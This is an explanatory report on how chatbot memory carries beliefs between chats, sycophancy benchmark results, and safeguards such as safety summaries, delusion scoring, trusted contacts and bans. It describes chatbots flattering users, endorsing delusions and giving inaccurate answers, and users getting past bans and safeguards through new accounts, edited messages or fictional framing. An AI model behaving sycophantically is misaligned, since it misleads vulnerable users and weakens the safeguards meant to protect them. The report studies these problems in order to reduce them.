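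Deleting a conversation doesn't reliably remove it from memory. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, a deleted chat disappears from view immediately, and OpenAI schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days, with exceptions for security and legal duties. A memory saved from that chat stays until the user deletes it separately. Choosing "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT less likely to bring something up but doesn't delete the source.

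Claude's older memory system, which Anthropic still documented in August 2026 for some business customers, updated a summary within 24 hours and dropped deleted conversations from it. The current system saves topics as the user chats and keeps them after the conversation is deleted. A user who deletes a chat out of embarrassment over a delusional spiral now has to find and delete the memory entries as well.

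It is harder to tell what Gemini brings into a new chat. Google automatically deletes Gemini activity older than 18 months unless the user changes the setting, and keeps conversations for up to 72 hours even with Keep Activity off. Google (2026) also lists a "Memory summary" control in its privacy information. MemoryPlugin claims in its blog post *How Gemini Remembers You (and When It Won't)* that deleted chats soon stop affecting replies, but the company sells a memory product, so the claim deserves some caution. Grush found that an activity log had largely replaced Gemini's old list of memories, which makes it harder for users to see what Gemini has stored.

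Turning memory off doesn't always rule out later use of past chats either. If a ChatGPT user turns memory off for a month and then on again, ChatGPT may learn from any chats still in the history, while Claude doesn't go back over conversations held while memory was paused. OpenAI also uses past conversations for some limited safety purposes, whatever the memory setting.

Unrecorded chats come closest to an empty new chat, where the model should carry nothing over. OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* describes an "Unpersonalized" option that leaves out both memory and custom instructions. Anthropic's *Use incognito chats* explains that Claude's incognito chats ignore memory but can still use the user's personal preferences and custom styles. Persona text stored in either would still reach the model. MediaPost's *Google Gives Gemini AI Chat Memory, Delete Functions* reports that Gemini's temporary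 chats stay out of the recent chat list and the activity record.

Users have to choose most of these options before the first message. ChatGPT fixes the personalisation setting of a temporary chat once it starts, and Claude does the same with the memory switch for a single chat. This suits someone planning a surprise party, who knows in advance what to keep out of memory, but it is less useful when a chat about gravity unexpectedly turns, over several hours, into one the user would want forgotten.

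### Whether a service remembers chats that ended in an exit

Anthropic lists three kinds of chat that Claude doesn't remember: incognito chats, chats with memory turned off, and chats that used linked financial accounts. Chats that Claude ended aren't on the list, so Claude probably remembers them like any other. An exit would come too late to keep much out of memory anyway, because Claude saves topics during the conversation. Anything it saved at turn 20 is already in memory when the chat closes at turn 60.

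It is less clear whether memory records the exit itself. Claude could in principle save a note that it ended a conversation after repeated requests for threatening messages, but Anthropic doesn't mention any such note.

Claude's default filter on sensitive topics could lead it to remember a delusion but not the signs that the user is unwell. Unless the user opts in, Claude doesn't store sensitive topics such as health, religious beliefs and politics. The theory of gravity looks like an ongoing project, which Claude is supposed to remember. If the man also mentions that he hasn't slept for four days, Claude may well leave that out because it concerns his health. His next chat would then start with the theory but no record of the lost sleep. Anthropic has good privacy reasons for the filter, which should also keep out many spiritual delusions. The company applies other safeguards to memory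 too, but gives no details of them.

Gemini won't save information when Google's systems detect a possible violation of the company's terms. That might exclude part of an abusive exchange, but a friendly conversation in which a user and a chatbot claim to have overturned physics doesn't violate those terms.

After a user locks a chat in ChatGPT, new messages in it don't personalise other chats, but ChatGPT keeps whatever it had learned before the lock. Locking a chat after an exit would have the same limitation. To keep the drift out of new chats, a service would have to remove memory entries saved well before the exit.

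### Testing whether stored beliefs sway the model

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter a user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interest. It is narrower than drift, but researchers can test it with and without memories. Pulipaka and colleagues, who released PersistBench in February 2026, tested 18 models on 200 sycophancy cases.

Each case pairs a list of 4 to 16 memories with a question that should get a neutral answer. In a made-up example, the memories might include a manager's conviction that people who work from home are lazy, and the question might ask how to plan a team's week. The researchers put the memories into realistic operator instructions and had the model answer three times. A judge model scored each answer from 1 to 5 for how much the memories had improperly influenced it. An answer failed if it scored 3 or more, and a case failed if any of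 its three answers failed.

By that standard, 13 of the 18 models failed more than 90% of the cases, and the median failure rate was 97.8%. The three-try rule raises the failure rates, most for the better models.

| Model | Failed at least once in three tries | Failed on a single try |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 36% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 83.5% | 68.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 87.5% | 76% |
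| GPT-4o | 88% | 69.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 95.5% |
| Grok 4 | 100% | 99% |

The researchers built the cases to provoke failure, so these rates don't show how often models fail in daily use. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro write combinations of memories and questions, tried them on three models, and used a search algorithm that concentrated on variations of those that had already caused failures. They then tried the best candidates on further models, and human reviewers removed any that seemed unnatural. Of 660 combinations from the search, 200 ended up in the benchmark.

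Pulipaka and colleagues nevertheless consider the sycophancy cases close to realistic use and an approximation of the risk in real products. The reviewers' checks support the claim that such cases could occur. But a search for failures can't show how often they occur, and a user whose memories cover a vegetarian diet and a preference for short answers may never encounter one.

The control experiments are more informative because they kept the questions the same and changed only the memories. When the researchers ran five of the models without any memories, the average failure rate was about 30%. Even that may be too high, since the judge could still see the memories and might have mistaken a coincidence for agreement. In another control, the researchers replaced the memories in 50 cases with memories chosen at random from other cases, and failure rates fell from 59–100% to 6–42%. The content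 of the memories therefore caused most of the failures, at least in these cases.

When the researchers gave the model only those memories whose text closely resembled the question, sycophancy failures fell from 88% to 14%. But on a separate set of questions that the model needed a memory to answer well, failures rose from 20% to 97%. Having another model choose the relevant memories left sycophancy almost unchanged, presumably because a memory that biases an answer is often relevant to the question, as the man's belief in his theory is to a question about gravity.

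### When memory keeps the correction

PersistBench starts with existing memories, so it can't show what happens to a chatbot's objections when a service condenses a conversation. Bensal and colleagues at the AI company Writer tested this in *Recalling Too Well*, released in June 2026.

The researchers took 398 multiple-choice questions on science and medicine and 200 moral dilemmas. For each, a model generated a plausible misconception that would lead to a particular wrong answer. Two models then simulated a conversation, of up to four turns each, between a user who held the misconception and an assistant. The tested model then answered the original question with no history, with the full transcript, or with the memories that Mem0, MemOS or Zep had extracted from the conversation. These three are commercial memory systems that developers add to their own products.

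The researchers looked only at questions that the model got right with no history, and counted how often it switched to the user's wrong answer. If it switched on 41 of 100 such questions, the sycophancy rate was 41%.

The memories did much more damage than the full transcript, which did little. On the moral dilemmas, GPT-5.2's rate was 5.7% with the transcript, 18.1% with Zep, 34.3% with MemOS and 41.2% with Mem0. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate rose from 1.6% with the transcript to 40.2% with Mem0. The effect was much smaller on science questions, where GPT-5.2's rate rose from 1.1% to between 2.6% and 3.7%, perhaps because a model is less likely to defer when it can answer a chemistry question correctly.

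A few lines of memory can mislead a model more than the whole conversation they came from. Bensal and colleagues trace this mainly to extraction, which tends to keep what the user said and drop what the assistant replied. The memory may therefore contain a user's misconception without the assistant's answer to it.

They then varied whether the assistant supported or criticised the misconception. In one version, the user accepted the criticism and admitted the error.

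| What happened in the earlier chat | Full transcript | Mem0 | MemOS | Zep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral: assistant supported the user | 15.5% | 43.7% | 43.7% | 24.8% |
| Moral: assistant pushed back | 5.3% | 42.1% | 31.0% | 15.7% |
| Moral: assistant pushed back and user admitted the error | 0.9% | 6.9% | 5.8% | 6.3% |
| Science: assistant supported the user | 2.8% | 4.1% | 4.2% | 8.5% |
| Science: assistant pushed back | 1.0% | 2.7% | 1.5% | 3.6% |
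| Science: assistant pushed back and user admitted the error | 0.8% | 1.3% | 1.5% | 1.3% |

With Zep, the assistant's pushback in an earlier chat cut sycophancy from 24.8% to 15.7% on the moral dilemmas and from 8.5% to 3.6% on the science questions, so Zep evidently stored some of the objections. With Mem0, sycophancy on the moral dilemmas fell only from 43.7% to 42.1%, so pushback on those questions had almost no effect on later chats. Sycophancy was far lower with all three systems when the user had admitted the error, because the correction was then among the things the user had said.

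Memory can therefore carry redirections as well as false beliefs into a new chat. If someone like Allan Brooks, who eventually saw that he had been wrong, told the chatbot so, a memory of this might protect him in later chats. The man with the theory of gravity benefits less because he admits nothing before the exit, like the simulated users who were told they were wrong and didn't accept it. Whether his next chat is more careful could depend on whether his service's memory works more like Zep or Mem0, which he can't know.

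The researchers also tested three changes to Mem0. Adding a warning that memories might contain misconceptions cut sycophancy on the moral dilemmas from 41.0% to 26.5%. Including the assistant's side of the conversation in extraction lowered it to 20.3%, and replacing extraction with a prose summary of both sides lowered it to 12.8%. The last two changes also did slightly better than ordinary Mem0 on a separate test of factual recall.

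Neither of these is ready for use in a product. When Mem0 received the assistant's turns, it typically recorded the misconception and the correction as two conflicting opinions of the same user. The summaries had no way to resolve contradictions as they accumulated, which would be a serious weakness after 300 chats. Still, the result suggests that a branch started from a summary could preserve a warning if the summary records who said what.

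The low rates with a full transcript don't show that old conversations are harmless, since Lee's full history made GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Pro much worse. The conversations in *Recalling Too Well* were short, and in the main experiment the assistant's replies were meant only to be helpful. When the replies supported the misconception instead, the rate with the full transcript rose to 15.5%. A transcript of a real spiral, with thousands of supportive replies, could easily do more harm than a one-line memory.

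### Memory and ordinary questions

Memory can also affect conversations that have nothing to do with the stored belief. For *OP-Bench*, Hu, Long and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,700 questions around the profiles of 20 people from an existing collection of long dialogues. They tested six models without memory and with four kinds of memory system. Every model's overall score was lower with every memory system, by between 26.2% and 61.1%.

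Most of that drop reflects how models use personal details, not whether they agree with the user. More than half the questions test whether a model keeps repeating the same details, and another quarter test whether it brings them up where they don't belong. The sycophancy scores are more relevant to drift, and they fell as well. On a scale where 100 means complete resistance to sycophancy, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 88.6 without memory and between 55.8 and 62.0 with memory when a user's question contained a factual error. On moral and social dilemmas, its resistance to taking the user's side fell from 87.8 to between 56.2 and 67.0.

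Hu and colleagues looked for the cause inside the models. After adjusting for length, the models gave stored memories more than twice as much attention as the user's question. The memory systems also supplied memories even when the question was on a completely different subject.

This could undo one of the simplest remedies for drift, changing the subject to something practical. If the man opens a new chat to ask for a soup recipe, the memory feature might lead the chatbot to compare simmering to his theory of gravity, which would bring the conversation back to the theory.

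These benchmarks all use invented or adapted conversations. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) instead recruited 38 US college students to use a chatbot for two weeks. The students asked whatever they normally would, sending an average of 90 queries each. Five models then answered requests for personal advice with and without each student's history, and a judge model assessed whether the advice was overly agreeable or flattering.

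The history came in two forms, the conversation itself and a memory profile condensed from it. Memory profiles raised agreement by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini, a larger effect than any other form of context had on these models. Llama 4 Scout's agreement rose by 25% with the conversation but didn't change significantly with the profile. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change with either.

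Three of the five models fit the finding in *Recalling Too Well* that condensed memories increase agreement more than the full history does. But the effect probably has different causes in the two studies. A student's profile needn't contain any misconception about the advice in question. It may simply make the model respond the way people do to someone they know and would rather not offend. Llama 4 Scout also became 15% more agreeable after conversations that weren't the student's, so some of the effect in that model comes from having any history.

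Jain and colleagues also asked the students to rate political explanations. These reflected a student's own views more closely only when the model had worked out what those views were. A memory feature might therefore lead a model to reflect its user's views more closely as it stores more about them, though two weeks is too short to show this.

### From test questions to months of conversation

Sycophancy on a test question is very different from the drift in a delusional spiral. A benchmark usually checks one reply, which no real user reads. A model that wrongly sides with a user about a quarrel with a flatmate won't necessarily endorse a delusion for months.

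Real memory features also create a feedback loop that these studies leave out. A flattering reply strengthens the user's belief, the user states it more firmly, the service stores the firmer version, and the next chat starts from that version. Pulipaka and colleagues had a model write the memories, Bensal and colleagues extracted theirs from a single short conversation, and Hu and colleagues used finished dialogues. During the two weeks, Jain's students never saw the replies that used their memory profiles, because the researchers generated those replies afterwards. Over several months, the loop might make the belief much stronger, or a sensible model might correct the stored belief a little in each new chat.

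To measure this directly, researchers could randomly assign volunteers to have memory on or off for several months and score their chats for the behaviours that Moore and colleagues counted, such as endorsing a delusion. They would need many volunteers, since few people develop delusions, and they would have to turn memory off for anyone who was visibly getting worse. A company could instead compare existing customers with and without memory, but people who turn memory off are probably already more wary of chatbots.

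The one hint from real use is the difference *DelusionEval* found between GPT-4o's replies in the app and through the API, but memory is only one of several possible reasons for it.

### How carry-over changes what an exit does

None of these studies measured carry-over, but a hypothetical example can show why it matters. Suppose drift grows by 1 point a turn, an exit closes the chat when drift reaches 10, and the user immediately opens a new one.

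With no carry-over, every chat starts at 0 points of drift and closes when it reaches 10, after ten turns. If drift rises steadily, it averages 5 points. If memory brings back 80% of the drift, the first chat is unchanged, but each later chat starts at 8 points and closes after two turns, so drift in those chats averages 9 points.

The exit still helps in the second case, since drift never goes above 10. But average drift nearly doubles, and the user spends almost the whole time close to the limit. The number of exits in the first 100 turns also rises from 10 without carry-over to 46 with it.

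Next, suppose the exit closes each chat after ten turns, whatever the drift level. Without carry-over, this makes no difference, because drift still goes from 0 to 10 in every chat. With 80% carry-over, the two rules give very different results.

| Chat | Exit when drift reaches 10 | Exit after ten turns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Drift goes from 0 to 10 | Drift goes from 0 to 10 |
| 2 | 8 to 10 | 8 to 18 |
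| 3 | 8 to 10 | 14.4 to 24.4 |
| 5 | 8 to 10 | 23.6 to 33.6 |
| 10 | 8 to 10 | 34.6 to 44.6 |
| In the long run | 8 to 10 | 40 to 50 |

Under the turn-counting rule, each chat ends at 80% of the previous chat's final level plus 10 points. The level stops rising when a chat ends at the same level as the one before. If that level is *D*, then *D* = 0.8*D* + 10, so *D* = 10/(1 − 0.8) = 50. The limit would be 20 with 50% carry-over and 100 with 90%. If everything carried over, there would be no limit, and closing the chat would only briefly interrupt the rise.

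The exit's trigger therefore matters a great deal when memory is on. A company that tested both rules on accounts without memory would find them equally good, but would get very different results from customers with memory on.

Drift has to be measured against the model's intended character. Measuring how much the model has changed since the chat began would be a subtler version of the same mistake. In this example, a rise of 10 points always takes ten turns, so a rule based on that change would behave exactly like counting turns.

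Current products don't follow either rule exactly. Anthropic's exit depends on whether redirection has failed, not on how far the chat has drifted, while break reminders are closer to counting turns.

Several assumptions in this example are untested. Drift may not grow steadily, or may not grow at all, since GPT-5.2 became safer as Lee's history got longer. Drift may also not be a single quantity that a service can measure in points. The user might give up after the fifth exit, or come back angrier and drift faster. The 80% figure is arbitrary, and the real share presumably varies with the service, the subject and what the memory feature saved.

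The example also assumes that a chat passes on only its drift, but *Recalling Too Well* found that some memory systems pass on objections too. Suppose that a stored objection cut carry-over from 80% to 20%. With the exit that measures drift, each new chat would start at 2 points and run for eight turns, with an average drift of 6 points. With the exit that counts turns, drift would level off at 12.5 points instead of 50. In this example, improving what memory keeps from the last few turns does far more good than making the exit stricter.

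## Can a safeguard follow the user from one chat to the next?

A company can attach a safeguard to an account instead of a single conversation, so opening a new chat doesn't remove it. The mildest example is a temporary note to the model about earlier signs of danger, and the harshest is a ban. OpenAI has published more than its competitors about these safeguards, so most of the evidence concerns ChatGPT.

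### How safety summaries work

OpenAI introduced safety summaries in May 2026 for dangers that only become clear across several chats. Suppose a woman spends Monday evening telling ChatGPT that a former colleague ruined her life and deserves to suffer for it. On Wednesday she opens a new chat and asks how to find out what hours someone works, which is an ordinary question without Monday's chat.

After a conversation like Monday's, a model that OpenAI trained for safety reasoning can write a short, factual note about it. OpenAI reserves these notes for rare, high-risk situations but hasn't published the exact trigger. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised the company on when to create a note, how much of the earlier conversation to consider, and how long ChatGPT should take the note into account.

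ChatGPT uses the note in a later chat only if it is relevant to a serious safety concern. OpenAI also trained ChatGPT to respond to such notes by calming the situation, withholding details or steering the user towards something safer. That training matters because Aquilina and colleagues found that summarising a conversation could make small models less likely to suggest help. On Wednesday, ChatGPT might decline to help the woman find the colleague, and might ask how she has been since Monday.

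| | Ordinary memory | Safety summary |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Personal, convenient replies | Careful replies when someone may be in danger |
| Content | Preferences, projects and other details | Short notes on earlier signs of risk |
| When ChatGPT uses it | Whenever it seems likely to improve a reply | Only when it bears on a serious safety concern |
| How long it lasts | Often until the user deletes it | A limited time, which OpenAI doesn't specify |
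| Effect of turning memory off | ChatGPT stops using it | None |

### What OpenAI's results leave out

OpenAI tested the update on invented high-risk cases that spanned several chats. With GPT-5.5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model at the time, safe responses improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases of harm to others. The company didn't publish starting levels or specify whether these are relative gains or percentage points.

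In October 2025 OpenAI reported that a new version of GPT-5 behaved as intended in 91% of a set of difficult self-harm conversations, up from 77%. An announcement could describe this improvement as a gain of 14 percentage points, a relative gain of 18%, or a 61% cut in failures.

The most natural reading of the 2026 figures is that they show relative gains in safe responses. If that is correct, ChatGPT responded safely in at most 72% of the self-harm cases and 66% of the harm-to-others cases before the update, since any higher starting rate would have put the updated rate above 100%. These tests were deliberately hard, so the failure rate in everyday use was probably much lower.

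The figures also don't isolate the effect of the notes. The same update changed OpenAI's policies and trained ChatGPT to recognise warning signs, which could have improved the responses too.

OpenAI checked the notes in more than 4,000 evaluations, and they averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The accuracy average could mean that two-thirds of the notes were perfect and a third scored only 3, or that most had a small flaw. A small flaw may not matter much, but a note that attributes a character's violent thoughts to the novelist who wrote them could make her next chat worse.

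Later models seem to have improved further at handling danger that comes from the broader context instead of an explicit request. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, from September 2026, describes safer responses in these cases than GPT-5.6 Sol gave. That context could lie entirely within one chat, so the finding doesn't show whether the notes have improved.

### Which risks and chats the notes cover

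Safety summaries cover self-harm and harm to others. OpenAI may try similar methods for biological and cyber risks, but it hasn't announced plans to cover delusions or emotional dependence. A summary for the man with the theory of gravity might record that he asked ChatGPT to write threatening messages to a physicist, but probably not that he had come to believe a false theory or that ChatGPT had praised it for forty turns.

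OpenAI tries to reduce delusion and emotional dependence mainly through training and testing its models. The system card *GPT-5.5 Instant* includes simulated extended conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. But progress on one of these problems doesn't guarantee progress on the others. In *GPT-Live*, a system card for voice models, the main new model scored 0.96 on difficult self-harm prompts, up from 0.89 for its predecessor, but its emotional reliance score fell from 0.88 to 0.82.

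OpenAI could extend the notes to delusions. The finding that remembered pushback lowers sycophancy suggests this is worth testing. Delusions would be harder to record than suicide threats, though. In Aquilina and colleagues' study, people with clinical training agreed only moderately on which messages were delusional.

The notes can carry information from earlier chats into chats where ordinary memory doesn't work, because OpenAI's limited safety use of past conversations continues when memory is off and in temporary chats. It is less clear whether a temporary chat can produce a note, although OpenAI may keep a copy of the chat for safety purposes.

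Users may not know when a note has influenced a reply. ChatGPT can list the memories and past chats it used to personalise a response, but OpenAI warns that this list may be incomplete. The company's announcement and its help pages on memory and temporary chats describe no way to read, correct or delete a safety summary.

OpenAI also describes no way for a note to reach a second account, and the note doesn't transfer if the user moves to Claude or Gemini. If the woman asked her Wednesday question there, the model would have no record of Monday's chat unless she provided it.

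### Scoring the latest message

A service could instead assess the user from scratch at every message, which requires no stored record. In *AI Psychosis*, Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this with simulated users.

The researchers selected 1,166 Reddit users who posted at least 100 times in forums about experiences such as paranoia, hallucinations and feeling unreal. For comparison, they chose people with similar writing habits from forums on subjects such as cooking and engineering. A small model used five posts by each person to imitate that person for 34 turns of conversation with GPT-5, a Llama model or a Qwen model.

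The researchers also trained a classifier on posts from both kinds of forum. It gives each message a DelusionScore from 0 to 1, which estimates how likely the message is to contain delusion-related language. Two of the researchers rated a sample of conversation turns, and the classifier's scores fell into the same band as theirs 76% of the time.

In ordinary conversations, the simulated users from the first group averaged 0.72 to 0.75, and their scores rose by about 0.02 a turn. The comparison group averaged below 0.4, and its scores fell slightly. Scores rose fastest when the first group questioned whether reality was genuine, as Lee did.

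The researchers then ran the conversations again. Before each reply, they gave the chatbot the score of the user's latest message and told it only to respond accordingly. This reversed the trend in all three models, and scores fell by nearly 0.02 a turn.

In one exchange, a simulated user believed that a website's moderators were secretly discussing him. Without the score, the chatbot called this alarming and asked what other patterns he had noticed. With the score, it told him it couldn't confirm the moderators' intentions and offered to explain how moderation usually works or to help him find support.

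The effect may be smaller with real people. A simulated user is itself a language model, so it may follow the chatbot's lead more readily than a frightened person would. The researchers also used the same score to guide the chatbot and to measure the result, so a change of subject could look like a success. Two people read 100 of the conversations and labeled whether delusional language had increased. Their labels matched the condition 88% of the time, so the language did change. Shimgekar and colleagues caution that this doesn't show a change in anyone's beliefs.

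They tested only single conversations, but the method should still work in a new chat because it needs only the latest message. The score would help if Lee opened a new chat and immediately wrote that reality is a simulation, because the chatbot would receive a high score before its first reply. The woman's question about working hours would get a low score, however alarming Monday's conversation was, so a note about Monday would help in her case.

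### Alerts and age limits

Some account-level measures bring in another person. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that lets an adult name another adult as a contact. That person has a week to accept. If OpenAI's monitoring detects talk of self-harm that suggests serious danger, ChatGPT tells the user that it may alert the contact and offers ways to start a conversation with them. Trained staff then review the case, usually aiming to finish within an hour. If they share the concern, the contact receives a short message that says self-harm came up and encourages them to check in. The message includes nothing else from the chat.

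Starting a new chat doesn't erase what another person knows. A sister who phones that night will still know about the danger after the user has closed the conversation or even deleted the account.

The trusted contacts feature helps only those who set it up in advance, and many users may not know it exists. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) reports that a producer who created a new account saw no mention of it. When she asked ChatGPT's voice version about it, it suggested she might be thinking of another app. OpenAI told NPR that trusted contacts weren't yet available in voice chats and that adoption was good, but gave no numbers.

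The suicide prevention experts NPR interviewed saw some value in the idea. Ursula Whiteside, who runs a suicide prevention non-profit, said people in its focus groups wanted a way to choose a contact while they were thinking clearly. Jennifer Lockman, a psychologist, doubted that a chatbot could persuade people who already see themselves as a burden to involve someone else, though they may be the people who most need the alert.

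Parents whose account is linked to a teenager's can receive similar alerts about acute distress and manage some of the teenager's memory settings. A teenager who opens a separate account avoids both.

Age limits apply to everyone in an age group, whether or not they show signs of distress. OpenAI adds restrictions on sexual content and gore for users it believes are under 18. Character.AI, a service for chatting with fictional characters, went further, announcing in October 2025 that it would stop minors from having open-ended chats. A limit like that also works on role-play, because it doesn't depend on whether the user means what they write.

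It is hard to find out which users are minors. OpenAI estimates users' ages, requires some users to verify their identity or age, and may deactivate their accounts if they don't. The estimates will sometimes be wrong, and adults who are asked to verify must hand over personal information. If the Raine family's allegations are correct, knowing a user's age isn't enough.

### Bans and the Tumbler Ridge case

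A ban should work better than an exit because it closes every chat on the account. It fails if the user opens another account and the company doesn't notice, as happened before a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026.

Later that month, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, confirmed in a letter to a Canadian minister that the company had banned the perpetrator's ChatGPT account in June 2025. An automated system had detected the account. Human reviewers then examined it, found no "credible and imminent planning" and didn't contact the police. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since changed its criteria and would report the account if it discovered it today.

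OpenAI had a system for detecting banned users who return, but it missed the perpetrator's second account. The company found that account only after the perpetrator's name became public, and then gave it to the police. It promised to improve detection and concentrate on the most dangerous offenders.

The victims' lawyers dispute parts of this account. They allege that OpenAI's investigators considered the first account a credible threat and recommended telling the police, but that the company's global affairs team overruled them, according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). Mother Jones' *Victims Allege OpenAI Is Responsible for Mass Shooting* (2026) describes another suit alleging that the ban was only a one-off deactivation and that the help OpenAI published made it easy to return. Courts have yet to decide whether these allegations are true.

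The second account shows that a determined user can get past a ban, but one failure isn't enough to tell how often the detection system works. Better detection also might not have prevented the shooting, since OpenAI could have closed the second account without telling anyone, and the user could then have opened a third.

A ban can make a dangerous user harder to recognise if they open a new account, because the model no longer has the old chats, memories or safety notes it could have used in a new chat on the original account. If the user may hurt other people, banning them without telling the police could therefore remove the warning signs without reducing the danger.

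### Which measure helps with which route

Nobody has tested all these measures against the four routes. The table shows what each would probably do, given how it works.

| Measure | New chat | Edited message | Fictional reframing | Carried context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety summary | Can restore earlier warning signs | May help if the note predates the edit | Helps if the user was open about the danger before | Adds a warning, but leaves the old text or memory in place |
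| Score of the latest message | Helps if the new message shows the problem | Judges only the new wording | May mistake a story for a delusion | Can detect a delusion in pasted text, but not in a stored memory |
| Alert to a contact or parent | The other person remains involved | The other person remains involved | Depends on whether reviewers believe the story | The other person remains involved |
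| Age limit | Applies in every chat | Still applies | Applies to fiction too | Still applies |
| Ban | Blocks new chats on that account | Blocks edits on that account | Blocks stories on that account | Old text can return through another account |

The effect of a safety summary on an edited message is the least certain entry, because OpenAI designed the summaries for separate chats and doesn't explain whether one can apply to a new branch of the same conversation. If it can, then after the man edits his message at turn 58, ChatGPT might still have a record of the threats he wanted to send.

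Most of these measures still don't handle fiction well. A safety summary can't help if the user has presented everything as a story from the start. An age limit avoids that problem but doesn't protect adults.

An alert that has already gone out can also help after the user switches to another company, because a worried friend can help no matter which chatbot the user opens. A safety summary or a ban has no effect at the other company, and a score or an age limit helps only if that company uses one too.

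### False alarms, privacy and lasting labels

When the danger is rare, most of the people a detector flags may be safe, as with the filter on dark fiction. OpenAI accepts some false alarms in order to find a useful share of the real cases.

OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning, or 1,500 in every million. A detector that found 90% of them and wrongly flagged only 1% of everyone else would produce 1,350 correct flags and 9,985 false ones, so about seven in eight flags would be wrong.

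Human review could greatly improve these figures. If reviewers cleared 95% of the false flags and kept 90% of the correct ones, 499 false flags and 1,215 correct ones would remain. But the reviewers would also dismiss 135 people who were in danger.

According to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*, OpenAI's automated system flagged and deactivated a man's account in August 2025. A lawsuit alleges that an employee reviewed the account the next day and decided that the suspension was a mistake, although the chats named people the man was targeting. A judge later ruled that the account should stay blocked.

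The harm from a false alarm depends on what the company does next. A mistaken safety note might make ChatGPT too cautious for a while, but a mistaken alert could frighten a relative, and a mistaken ban could make someone lose years of work. It makes sense to require less evidence for a note than for a ban. OpenAI found no meaningful preference between replies with and without safety summaries in everyday chats. That is reassuring for most users, but the few with an inaccurate note could have a worse experience that doesn't show up in the average.

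Privacy is a more basic objection, because the user may never have agreed to let a company judge their mental state. Shimgekar and colleagues consider a delusion score close to health data. They argue that a service using one should ask for consent and explain what it infers and how it uses and protects the result. Trusted contacts come closest to this standard, since the user and the contact both agree in advance and the alert leaves out the conversation. OpenAI said in 2025 that, for similar reasons, it wasn't referring self-harm cases to the police.

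Users don't have the same choice with safety summaries. The best argument against an off switch is that someone planning to hurt another person would use it. This is less convincing for self-harm, where only the user is at risk, though someone in a crisis might also switch off something they would later be glad to have.

A note can also become out of date. Someone who writes desperate messages one night may be well again a week later, and may not want a chatbot to keep treating them as fragile. OpenAI says it keeps notes for a limited time and uses them only when there is a serious concern. Users can't judge how well this addresses the problem without knowing whether the limit is days or months.

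OpenAI could publish the time limit without weakening the safeguard much. It could also let people read and dispute notes about self-harm but hide notes about threats to others, because someone planning violence could learn from those notes what to leave out next time.

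## Does an exit help if the user can return at once?

A user can start a new chat one click after Claude ends the old one, which is the best reason to doubt that the exit helps them. On this view, someone writing about a breakup at midnight will be writing about it again a minute later, and will be annoyed at the interruption. The opposing view is that the pause interrupts some people long enough that they go to bed, and that this is worth having even if everyone else returns.

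The two sides are partly arguing about different effects of an exit. It interrupts the user, and it also removes the old conversation from the model's context. The user can end the interruption at any time, but removing the context works without a pause. For a user like Lee, whose full history made GPT-4o much more dangerous, even an instant return to an empty chat could be a real improvement. The sceptics have a stronger case when the user edits the last message instead, because the new branch keeps both the momentum and the drift.

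### The proposal to let chatbots hang up

The best-known case for exits is James O'Donnell's *Why AI should be able to "hang up" on you*, published in MIT Technology Review in October 2025. He argued that endless humanlike text from a chatbot can feed delusions and worsen crises, yet almost no chatbot will end a conversation. Companies preferred redirection, which he considered easy to bypass. Anthropic had built an exit, but for the sake of the model.

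O'Donnell also reported the main objection. Giada Pistilli, chief ethicist at the AI company Hugging Face, told him that stopping a conversation can itself be dangerous if the user has become dependent on the chatbot. She suggested that companies might end a conversation when the model encourages someone to shun real relationships, or when delusional themes appear. OpenAI told him that experts had said continuing to talk might be better than cutting people off. O'Donnell concluded that companies should try to write rules, though it would be hard, and would have to decide how long to keep a user out. Anthropic's exit has no such period, so it is weaker than what he proposed.

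Moore, who led the study of 19 users' chat logs, similarly complained to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) that chatbots have no way to "tap the brakes" on a spiralling conversation. His comment leaves open whether they need an exit or something gentler.

Some evidence supports Pistilli's worry. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) asked people each week how sad they felt when their conversations with an AI ended. A model tuned to seek a relationship increased this sadness, along with every other sign of attachment they measured, even as people came to enjoy the conversations less. The question covered endings in general, so the results can't show how much worse an abrupt one would be. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' accounts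 of companion chatbots, describes users who relied on the chatbots to manage difficult emotions. An exit during a bad evening would remove that support while they were using it.

Such users are a small minority. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of weekly users showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. But they may be overrepresented in the conversations that an exit for delusions or dependence would end.

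A company can make the end of a service easier on users by announcing it in advance. Before Character.AI stopped open-ended chats for minors in November 2025, it limited those chats to two hours a day and planned to lower the limit over the following weeks, Fortune (2025) reported. That gave teenagers about a month to adjust, but also time to find a way round the ban. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of young people on Character.AI, says that it was easy to sign up with a false age and mentions anecdotal reports of young people still getting in.

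OpenAI has since moved closer to O'Donnell's position, at least on violence. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) reports that on 30 October 2026 the company announced plans to let ChatGPT end conversations in which someone seems fixated on violence or on seriously harming another person.

### What happens after an exit

No company has published how often users open a new chat after an exit, how soon they do so, whether they resume the same subject, or what state they are in when they return. Anthropic gave no figures on these points when it announced its exit feature, so both sides of the argument are guessing about them.

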